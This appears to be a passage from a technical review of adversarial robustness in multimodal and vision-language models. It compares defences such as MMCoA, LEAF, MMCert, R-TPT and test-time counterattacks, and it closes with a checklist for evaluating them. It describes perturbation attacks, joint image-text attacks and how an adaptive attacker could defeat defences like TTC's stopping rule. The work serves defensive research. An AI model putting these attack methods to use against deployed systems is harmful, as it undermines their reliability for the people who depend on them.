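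|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| FGSM-RS, without → with penalty | 55.8 → 68.5 | 40.5 → 56.4 | 1.8 → 3.1 |
| FGSM-EP, without → with penalty | 63.8 → 68.6 | 49.4 → 57.2 | 0.4 → 11.1 |
| FGSM-MEP, without → with penalty | 63.8 → 67.5 | 46.5 → 54.3 | 1.2 → 4.5 |
| FGSM-PCO, without → with penalty | 61.7 → 65.6 | 41.2 → 59.6 | 1.2 → 5.7 |

The penalty helps in every case, and clean accuracy usually changes by less than two points. The paper's headline improvements of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% are percentage-point gains, each the largest on its dataset. On CMU-MOSEI, three of the four methods gained less than five points in this test. Models on AVMNIST remain easy to attack however they are trained. UR-FUNNY has two answers that are about equally common, so a model that always gave the same one would score about 50%.

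It is unclear how much of this robustness carries over to real inputs. Zhang and colleagues ran one attack on raw inputs, with $\lambda = 0.1$ on CMU-MOSEI, mainly to expose the problem with shrinking features. VARMAT scored 39% to 54% with three of the training methods, but only 9.6% with FGSM-RS, which had produced the headline gain on that dataset. They warn that this attack can push inputs outside their natural range, so it may be too harsh. They give no scores for models trained without the penalty, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

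The penalty also does little to keep the gradients balanced across modalities. Gradient lengths of 3 and 1 give the same penalty as 2 and 2, although an attacker who can choose which modality to attack would prefer the first model. Penalising the squares of the lengths would favour the balanced model.

In a comparison relevant to the cross-channel effect, the researchers trained models against attacks on video alone, the most vulnerable modality in CMU-MOSEI, then attacked all the modalities. Three of the four methods scored between one and four points lower than when they had trained against attacks on all modalities, while the fourth scored about three points higher. Training against attacks on only the weakest input is therefore not a safe substitute for training against attacks on all of them, though these scores don't show whether the other inputs became weaker or just stayed weak.

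### Attacked images and attacked class names

For CLIP, the two things to protect are the image encoder and the text encoder. Image-only fine-tuning methods such as TeCoA teach the model to match attacked images with clean text. Zhou and colleagues add the reverse in MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training). If $x'$ is the attacked image, $t'$ the attacked text and $y$ the right class, the loss is

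$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{e^{\cos(f(x'),\,g(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x'),\,g(t_k))/\tau}} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{e^{\cos(f(x),\,g(t'_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x),\,g(t'_k))/\tau}}.$$

Each attacked input therefore has a clean target in the other modality. Zhou and colleagues rejected matching attacked images to attacked text because neither would be a useful target for the other. They also rejected matching each attacked input to its own clean version, as FARE does for images, because that doesn't train the two modalities to agree.

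The image attack is PGD with a budget of 1/255, using 10 steps in training and 100 in testing. The text attack, BERT-Attack, replaces one word, usually the class name, in a description such as "This is a photo of a dog". The replacement comes from ten candidates that a language model generates. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a small CLIP model fine-tuned and tested on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
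|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 59.2 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| Clean images and text | 64.6 | 3.9 | 17.6 | 3.5 |
| TeCoA | 63.3 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| MMCoA, attacked images only | 53.5 | 32.6 | 13.4 | 9.9 |
| MMCoA, attacked text only | 51.5 | 3.1 | 50.8 | 8.0 |
| MMCoA, both | 67.8 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

In these tests, training against attacks on one input does little or nothing to protect the other. TeCoA, which trains on attacked images, scores slightly lower under text attacks than ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Training on attacked text alone gives the model almost no protection against attacked images.

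The two halves of the loss also affect each other. Adding attacked images to attacked text lowers accuracy under text attacks from 50.8% to 41.3%, another case of training on one channel weakening another. Adding attacked text to attacked images raises accuracy under image attacks from 32.6% to 46.6%, but this gain may not come from the text. TeCoA uses essentially the same loss as the version with attacked images only, yet it scores nine points higher, and on TinyImageNet the gap is 27 points. Zhou and colleagues tuned TeCoA's learning rate and training length separately, so differences of this size may come from the training settings. MMCoA's five-point lead over TeCoA on attacked images is therefore weak evidence that training on text makes images safer.

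MMCoA's scores under joint attack are probably too high, because the attack could be stronger. Plain CLIP scores 1.8% when both inputs are attacked and 0.8% when only the image is. A worst-case attack on both can't do less damage than an attack on the image alone, since the attacker could leave the text unchanged. Zhou and colleagues compute the two attacks separately and then combine them, so an altered class name may sometimes undo the effect of the altered image. They also tried Co-Attack, which perturbs the text first and then fits the image to it, but CLIP kept 39.7% accuracy under it on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.3% under PGD on the image alone.

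Most of MMCoA's advantage also disappears on unfamiliar data. Zhou and colleagues took the models trained on all of ImageNet and tested them on 14 other datasets. Under the joint attack, MMCoA averaged 21.9% and TeCoA 20.5%. When only the images were attacked, TeCoA did slightly better. No method gave CLIP much extra protection against text attacks on these datasets, and with only a few training examples per class, fine-tuning on clean text worked best.

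The owner of a classifier usually writes the class names, so it isn't clear who would attack it this way. Searching for images with text is a more natural case, because the query comes from outside the system. On COCO, under Co-Attack with an image budget of 2/255, MMCoA ranked the right caption first for 13.2% of images, compared with 10.9% for TeCoA and 3.9% for CLIP. When captions were used to search for images, MMCoA and TeCoA tied at 7.4%.

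### A robust text encoder

Replacing a word, like MUROAN's deletions, can change what the text means. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which more than half of word-replacement attacks changed the meaning, and therefore limits its own attacks to single characters.

Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein efficient adversarial finetuning), applies FARE's idea to text. If $g_0$ is the original text encoder and $d$ counts the characters that someone has inserted, deleted or replaced, the loss for a caption $t$ is

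$$L_{\text{LEAF}} = \max_{d(t,\,t')\le k}\|g(t')-g_0(t)\|_2^2.$$

Characters can't change by small amounts, so the training attack searches by trial and error. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions in the caption and keeps the position where the space moves the vector furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the vector furthest. Attacking a batch of 128 captions takes about 3 seconds, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for two versions of Charmer, an older attack. Encoders trained with these attacks are about equally robust.

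The attack is not allowed to create a new English word. The results suggest that without this rule, training taught the encoder to treat some different words as the same. Clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined ordinary and robust versions of the image and text encoders in CLIP's ViT-L/14, using FARE for the robust image encoder and LEAF for the robust text encoder. AG-News tests sorting news articles by topic, and the attack on it changes one character. Scores are accuracy in per cent.

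| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Robust | Ordinary | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Ordinary | Robust | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Robust | Robust | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Again, making one encoder robust does not protect the other, and the same holds for two larger CLIP models. This is almost bound to happen with FARE and LEAF, because each method changes only one encoder. An altered caption moves the ordinary text encoder's vector just as far whichever image encoder is paired with it. The useful finding is that the two robust encoders still work together, with a loss of about four points on clean ImageNet pictures.

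LEAF also helps with image search. In a test on 1,000 queries, an attack changed two characters in each query to move its vector towards that of an unrelated sentence. With ordinary encoders, the attack reduced the share of queries that returned the right picture first from 49.1% to 30.7%. With both encoders robust, the share fell from 48.7% to 40.2%. In Stable Diffusion XL, which generates pictures from text, LEAF's encoders kept the pictures closer to the original caption when the attack changed the caption's characters.

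As a side effect, captions are easier to reconstruct from the robust encoder's vectors, with 46.4% of their words recovered instead of 34.4%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues present this as a gain in interpretability, but a company that stores vectors of private messages would have reason to be cautious.

### Two robust encoders can still fail together

Abad Rocamora and colleagues train the two encoders separately and say that attacks optimised on images and text together might still succeed. The earlier dog picture example shows why.

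In that example, turning the image vector by about 5 degrees made "dog" and "cat" score equally. An attacker who changes only the text can do the same by turning the "dog" vector about 2.4 degrees away from the image. Suppose adversarial training has limited image attacks to 3 degrees and text attacks to 1 degree. Neither attack is then enough on its own. But if the attacker uses both, the 3-degree turn of the image narrows the gap between the two scores from 0.04 to about 0.017, and the 1-degree turn of the text closes it.

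To withstand both attacks, each encoder needs a larger safety margin than it would need alone. Testing the encoders one at a time can't show whether the margins are large enough. A proper test would optimise the image and text together, alternating between them, and keep the worst result from this joint attack and from attacks on the image or text alone.

### Certificates for several inputs

All the scores above come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, offer a guarantee instead, which they describe as the first for multimodal models. Their method treats each input as a collection of elements, such as pixels or video frames, and works as follows:

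1. Choose a few elements of each input at random and hide the rest.
2. Run the model on the elements that remain.
3. Repeat this many times and give the most common answer.

An attacker who alters a few elements can influence only the samples that include at least one of them. Suppose the image has 1,000 elements, of which the method samples 20 and the attacker alters 10. The sound has 100 elements, of which the method samples 10 and the attacker alters 2. The share of samples that contain no altered element is

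$$u = \frac{\binom{990}{20}}{\binom{1000}{20}}\times\frac{\binom{98}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.816 \times 0.809 \approx 0.66.$$

The attacker can therefore change the model's answer on at most 34% of samples. In the worst case, all of these switch from the winning class to its closest rival. The winner loses 34 percentage points and the rival gains 34, so the winner needs a lead of more than 68 points to stay ahead. With two classes, that means more than about 84% of the vote.

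The theorem in *MMCert* covers any number of inputs and classes. If $p_A$ is the winner's share of the vote and $p_B$ the runner-up's, the condition for altered elements comes to

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-u),$$

apart from a negligible correction for rounding. This is the same as the simple bound, so the answer is again 84%. The theorem demands less when the attacker inserts or deletes elements. For the same numbers of elements, the winner needs about 75% of the vote against insertions and 67% against deletions. Deleting elements, as MUROAN does with words, adds nothing new, so any sample from the attacked input was already possible before the attack.

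These shares refer to all possible samples, so the method has to estimate them from a limited number. Wang and colleagues use 100 samples and require 99.9% confidence. In the two-class example, at least 96 of the 100 samples would have to agree.

The main test of MMCert uses RAVDESS, a set of clips in which actors speak with one of seven emotions. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio elements, and MMCert samples 5 of the frames and 1,000 of the audio elements. When the attacker may alter eight elements in each input, MMCert guarantees the right answer for more than 40% of clips. An older method for single inputs, which samples from one merged list of elements, guarantees it for none. When the attacker may alter ten elements in each input, MMCert's guaranteed accuracy also falls to zero, but it stays above 40% if the attacker can only add ten elements to each input and above 60%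 if the attacker can only delete ten.

The sudden drop to zero is little evidence about the model. With ten altered elements in each input, about 54% of samples are untouched, so the winner needs a lead of about 93 points. Even if all 100 samples agree, they only establish that the winner's true share is at least about 91.5%, so no clip could pass, however good the model. More samples would help only slightly, because at 12 altered elements in each input, fewer than half of the samples are untouched and even a unanimous vote isn't enough to pass.

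The guarantee covers only small attacks. Eight of the 108 frames are about a quarter of a second of video, and eight audio elements are less than half a millisecond of sound. Wang and colleagues also tested MMCert on finding the road in driving scenes, where it again beat the older method. Each scene has a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. In the main setting, the method samples 9,000 pixels from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image. By the same formula, it can't guarantee anything once an attacker alters more than about 30 pixels in each image, which is far fewer than a sticker on a nearby car would cover.

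MMCert does not protect against the most commonly studied attacks on images. PGD usually changes nearly every pixel by a few brightness steps, so every sample contains altered pixels and $u$ is zero. The size of the changes does not matter, because the method only counts how many elements the attacker has altered. Wang and colleagues leave other kinds of attack to future research.

The computation required also limits the method, because a hundred samples mean a hundred runs of the model for every answer, and a tighter guarantee needs more samples. The model also has to work with very little of its input, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs with at least 95% of the elements hidden. A model like LLaVA would need to answer each question a hundred times from about 2% of the pixels. Voting is also harder for captions than for yes-or-no answers, because a hundred captions of the same photograph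 will rarely match word for word.

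## Defences added when the model is used

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and certificates based on voting need about a hundred runs of the model for every answer. Test-time defences need less computation. They leave the model's weights unchanged and are applied when someone uses the model, for example by adding noise to the image, rewording the prompt or adjusting CLIP's class descriptions to each picture. They can raise scores under attack by tens of points, but often in tests where the attacker didn't account for the defence.

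### Random noise on the image

Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder, which scores close to zero under their ensemble of attacks. When they added random noise to each image before giving it to the model, scores under attack rose to about the level of models with robust encoders, while scores on clean images hardly changed.

An attacker who expects noise can prepare for it by maximising the average loss over $m$ noisy copies of the image:

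$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L(\theta,\,x+\delta+n_j,\,y).$$

This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Malik and colleagues built it into their ensemble, with a noise range that covered the defender's, and the defence still helped a great deal.

The strength of such a test depends on $m$. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 over the noise but varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 10. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single noisy copy gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging ten copies raises this to 62%, and averaging a hundred raises it to 84%. Errors partly cancel over many steps, so an attack may succeed with fewer copies. With few copies and few steps, however, it may fail only because its search was too noisy.

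Malik and colleagues also investigated why the noise helps. As they added more noise to the attacked images, the average cosine similarity between the visual tokens of those images and those of clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Noise also moved the features of attacked images much further than those of clean ones. Malik and colleagues infer that attacked images lie in an unstable region of the feature space, and that noise pushes them back towards the region of clean images. With their robust encoder and language model, the similarity was already high, so noise helped less.

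The noise must be strong enough to disturb the attack without hiding the picture. In a separate test on unattacked images, increasing Gaussian noise from the mildest to the most severe level lowered ordinary LLaVA's caption score on COCO by 34% and its accuracy on VQAv2 by 19%.

Adding weak noise to images may barely improve robustness. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added uniform noise of up to 4/255 to images before CLIP classified them. Under attacks of 1/255, average accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 3.9%. They found that weak noise moves the features of attacked images less than those of clean ones, while stronger noise moves them more. They call this "false stability", and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which proposes another test-time defence, describes the same reversal. Malik and colleagues describe their noise as strong, which may explain why it worked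 so much better, although they also used a different model and task.

Malik and colleagues state that the gain does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. They therefore present noise as a practical defence against attackers who don't fully know how the system is defended. This limits its use in open systems, because attackers can learn about the noise from the published code.

### Rewording the prompt

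Changing the prompt costs even less. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had reported that it could make vision-language models more robust, but they tested this with a single APGD attack. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger ensemble at 8/255. They put one of four additions before the usual request for a caption:

- a warning that the image could be adversarially perturbed
- a statement that it is adversarially perturbed
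- a random string of letters and digits
- an unrelated sentence about clouds over an ancient city

For LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the gains were now marginal. This is unsurprising, because a warning contains no information about the original image. Models with robust encoders gained more from the same changes, presumably because their visual tokens still preserved enough of the scene's content for the language model to use.

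The two random additions are a useful control. A string of letters can't warn the model about anything, so if it helps, it must do so for another reason. Any change to the prompt may make the perturbation less effective because the attacker optimised the image for the original wording. Malik and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew the new prompt could optimise for it instead.

### Tuning CLIP's text to each image

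CLIP offers another way to use text, because its class descriptions determine where the boundaries between classes lie. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, adjust these descriptions separately for each image, without labels or training data. Their method works as follows:

1. Make 64 views of the image by altering it at random.
2. Select the views that CLIP classifies most confidently.
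3. Adjust the prompt, which starts as "a photo of a", in a single step that makes CLIP more confident about each selected view.
4. Average the predictions for all the views, giving more weight to views whose image vectors lie close to those of other views.

An older method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), makes CLIP more confident about the average prediction instead. If $p_b$ are the class probabilities for view $b$, $\bar p$ is their average over $B$ views and $H$ is entropy, which is low when a prediction is confident, then

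$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[H(p_b)+D(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big].$$

The term $D$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is small when the views agree. Suppose CLIP gives "cat" 99% for an attacked picture of a dog and "dog" 60% for a rotated view. The average is 69.5% "cat", so TPT pushes the rotated view towards the wrong answer. Sheng and colleagues drop $D$, so their method pushes the rotated view towards "dog". It still pushes the attacked image towards "cat", but that image has less influence on the prompt because CLIP is already nearly certain about it.

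The table shows how much each part contributes. The figures are average accuracies in per cent on eight datasets, for a CLIP ResNet-50 under PGD at 1/255.

| Combining the views | Prompt tuning | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| None | Yes | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Plain average | No | 50.6 | 41.3 |
| Plain average | Yes | 53.3 | 44.3 |
| Weighted average | No | 51.6 | 44.3 |
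| Weighted average | Yes | 53.7 | 45.8 |

Nearly all the robustness comes from averaging the altered images. Tuning the text adds 1.5 points to the weighted average under attack and about two points on clean images. Tuning alone has almost no effect, because it adds no independent information about the picture and can only increase CLIP's confidence in the image encoder's output.

The results for the Aircraft dataset look wrong, because every method, including undefended CLIP, has exactly the same accuracy on clean and attacked images. Excluding Aircraft, average accuracy under attack is 0.5% for undefended CLIP and 49.9% for R-TPT, so the error doesn't explain the improvement.

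The choice of attack matters more. Sheng and colleagues computed the perturbations on ordinary CLIP, using 7 PGD steps for the ResNet and 100 steps at 4/255 for a ViT-B/16. R-TPT raised accuracy on the ViT-B/16 from 3.0% to 41.2%. They argue that this setup is realistic because attackers work with public models and don't know what defence the victim has added. They also tried three other attack algorithms, which search for perturbations differently, but the attacker still doesn't know about the defence.

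The R-TPT paper's own results show how much it can matter which model the perturbations are made for. In its comparison with adversarially trained encoders, TeCoA's score fell only from 33.4% on clean images to 32.2% on attacked ones, apparently because the perturbations were made for ordinary CLIP. In another test, where the attack targeted the TeCoA model itself at the same budget, it scored 13.1%, so the perturbations made for CLIP had exposed little of its weakness. R-TPT's scores also come from perturbations made for CLIP without R-TPT.

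Since averaging provides most of the protection, an attacker could ignore the prompt tuning and optimise one perturbation to work across many randomly altered views, which is the same idea as averaging over noise.

Later papers have compared R-TPT with newer defences. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), R-TPT scored 60.0% on attacked ImageNet pictures, just below the 60.7% of the paper's own method. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports that a successor, A-TPT, scored five points higher than R-TPT on a ViT-B/32. *TAPT* (2024) also tunes a prompt for each test image. It is unclear whether anyone has attacked R-TPT with full knowledge of how it works.

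### Counterattacking the image

Xing and colleagues' main method leaves the text alone and uses an attack as a defence. Their test-time counterattack (TTC) takes the image it receives, $x$, and looks for a small change that moves its vector as far as possible from where it started:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2.$$

This is meant to move an attacked image out of the region where the attacker put it. To protect clean images, TTC first adds random noise. If the noise moves the vector by at least 20% of its length, TTC treats the image as clean and stops.

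The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 16 datasets, under ten steps of PGD. The clean scores are from the 1/255 setting. For attacks of 4/255, TTC uses more steps, and its clean accuracy falls to 56.0%.

| Defence | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Random noise | 61.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Average of nine flipped and cropped views | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
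| TTC | 59.8 | 39.2 | 20.6 |

Here too, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a rival method, points out that moving an image away from the wrong answer doesn't necessarily move it towards the right one.

An adaptive attacker could exploit TTC's stopping rule by looking for a perturbation that fools CLIP and also makes the image vector move a lot under noise. TTC would then treat the image as clean and add only noise, which gives almost no protection, as the table shows. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat test-time defences, and discuss possible attacks on TTC in an appendix.

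### Why the gains often disappear

The best-documented reason for caution about such defences comes from a study of ordinary image classifiers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested a range of then-recent defences that, like R-TPT and TTC, run an optimisation for each input. ("Adaptive" describes the defences, not the attacks.) None was significantly better than a static model, which treats every input in the same way. Some made the underlying model less robust as well as slower.

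A common reason for such failures is that the original test used perturbations computed against the undefended model. The defence then only has to disturb them slightly to pass, and the attacker never adapts the attack to the defence.

Even an attack on the complete system can fail for technical reasons. Selecting the most confident views, or stopping at a threshold, involves abrupt choices that provide no useful gradient. Random alterations make the gradients noisy. An optimisation inside the defence makes each attack step take more computation, so researchers may use fewer steps. In each case the model looks robust because the attack searches badly, much as PGD stalls when a model's class scores are very large. The attacker can often work around these problems, for example by replacing an abrupt choice with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

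Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising, and they extended an earlier checklist for evaluating defences with steps specific to test-time ones.

### What a credible test must report

Any defence needs a careful test, but randomness and per-image optimisation make some details especially important. A credible report should state:

1. What the attacker knows. At least one attack should target the complete defended system, with its settings known to the attacker. Results against less informed attackers are useful too, but only as a separate figure.
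2. How many steps the attack takes. The researchers should keep increasing the number until accuracy stops falling. Ten steps may be plenty for an undefended model and far too few for one that adds noise.
3. How many times the attack restarts from a new random point. An image should count as robust only if it survives every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, 70% of images would survive one attempt but only about 3% would survive ten.
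4. The perturbation budget, with results for several values. Accuracy should fall to chance or below when the budget is large enough to replace the whole image. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty.
5. How the attack averages over randomness, including the number of random draws per gradient. The report should also say how often the researchers ran the defended model on each finished image. If it answers correctly 70% of the time, an attacker who can submit the image five times has an 83% chance of at least one wrong answer.

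Researchers should also run the same attacks on the model without the defence, since Croce and colleagues found that some defences make the model less robust. They should report clean accuracy and running time too. R-TPT takes 0.58 seconds per image with 64 views, or almost seven days for a million images on one graphics card. With 16 views it takes 0.20 seconds, and its accuracy under attack is only one point lower.
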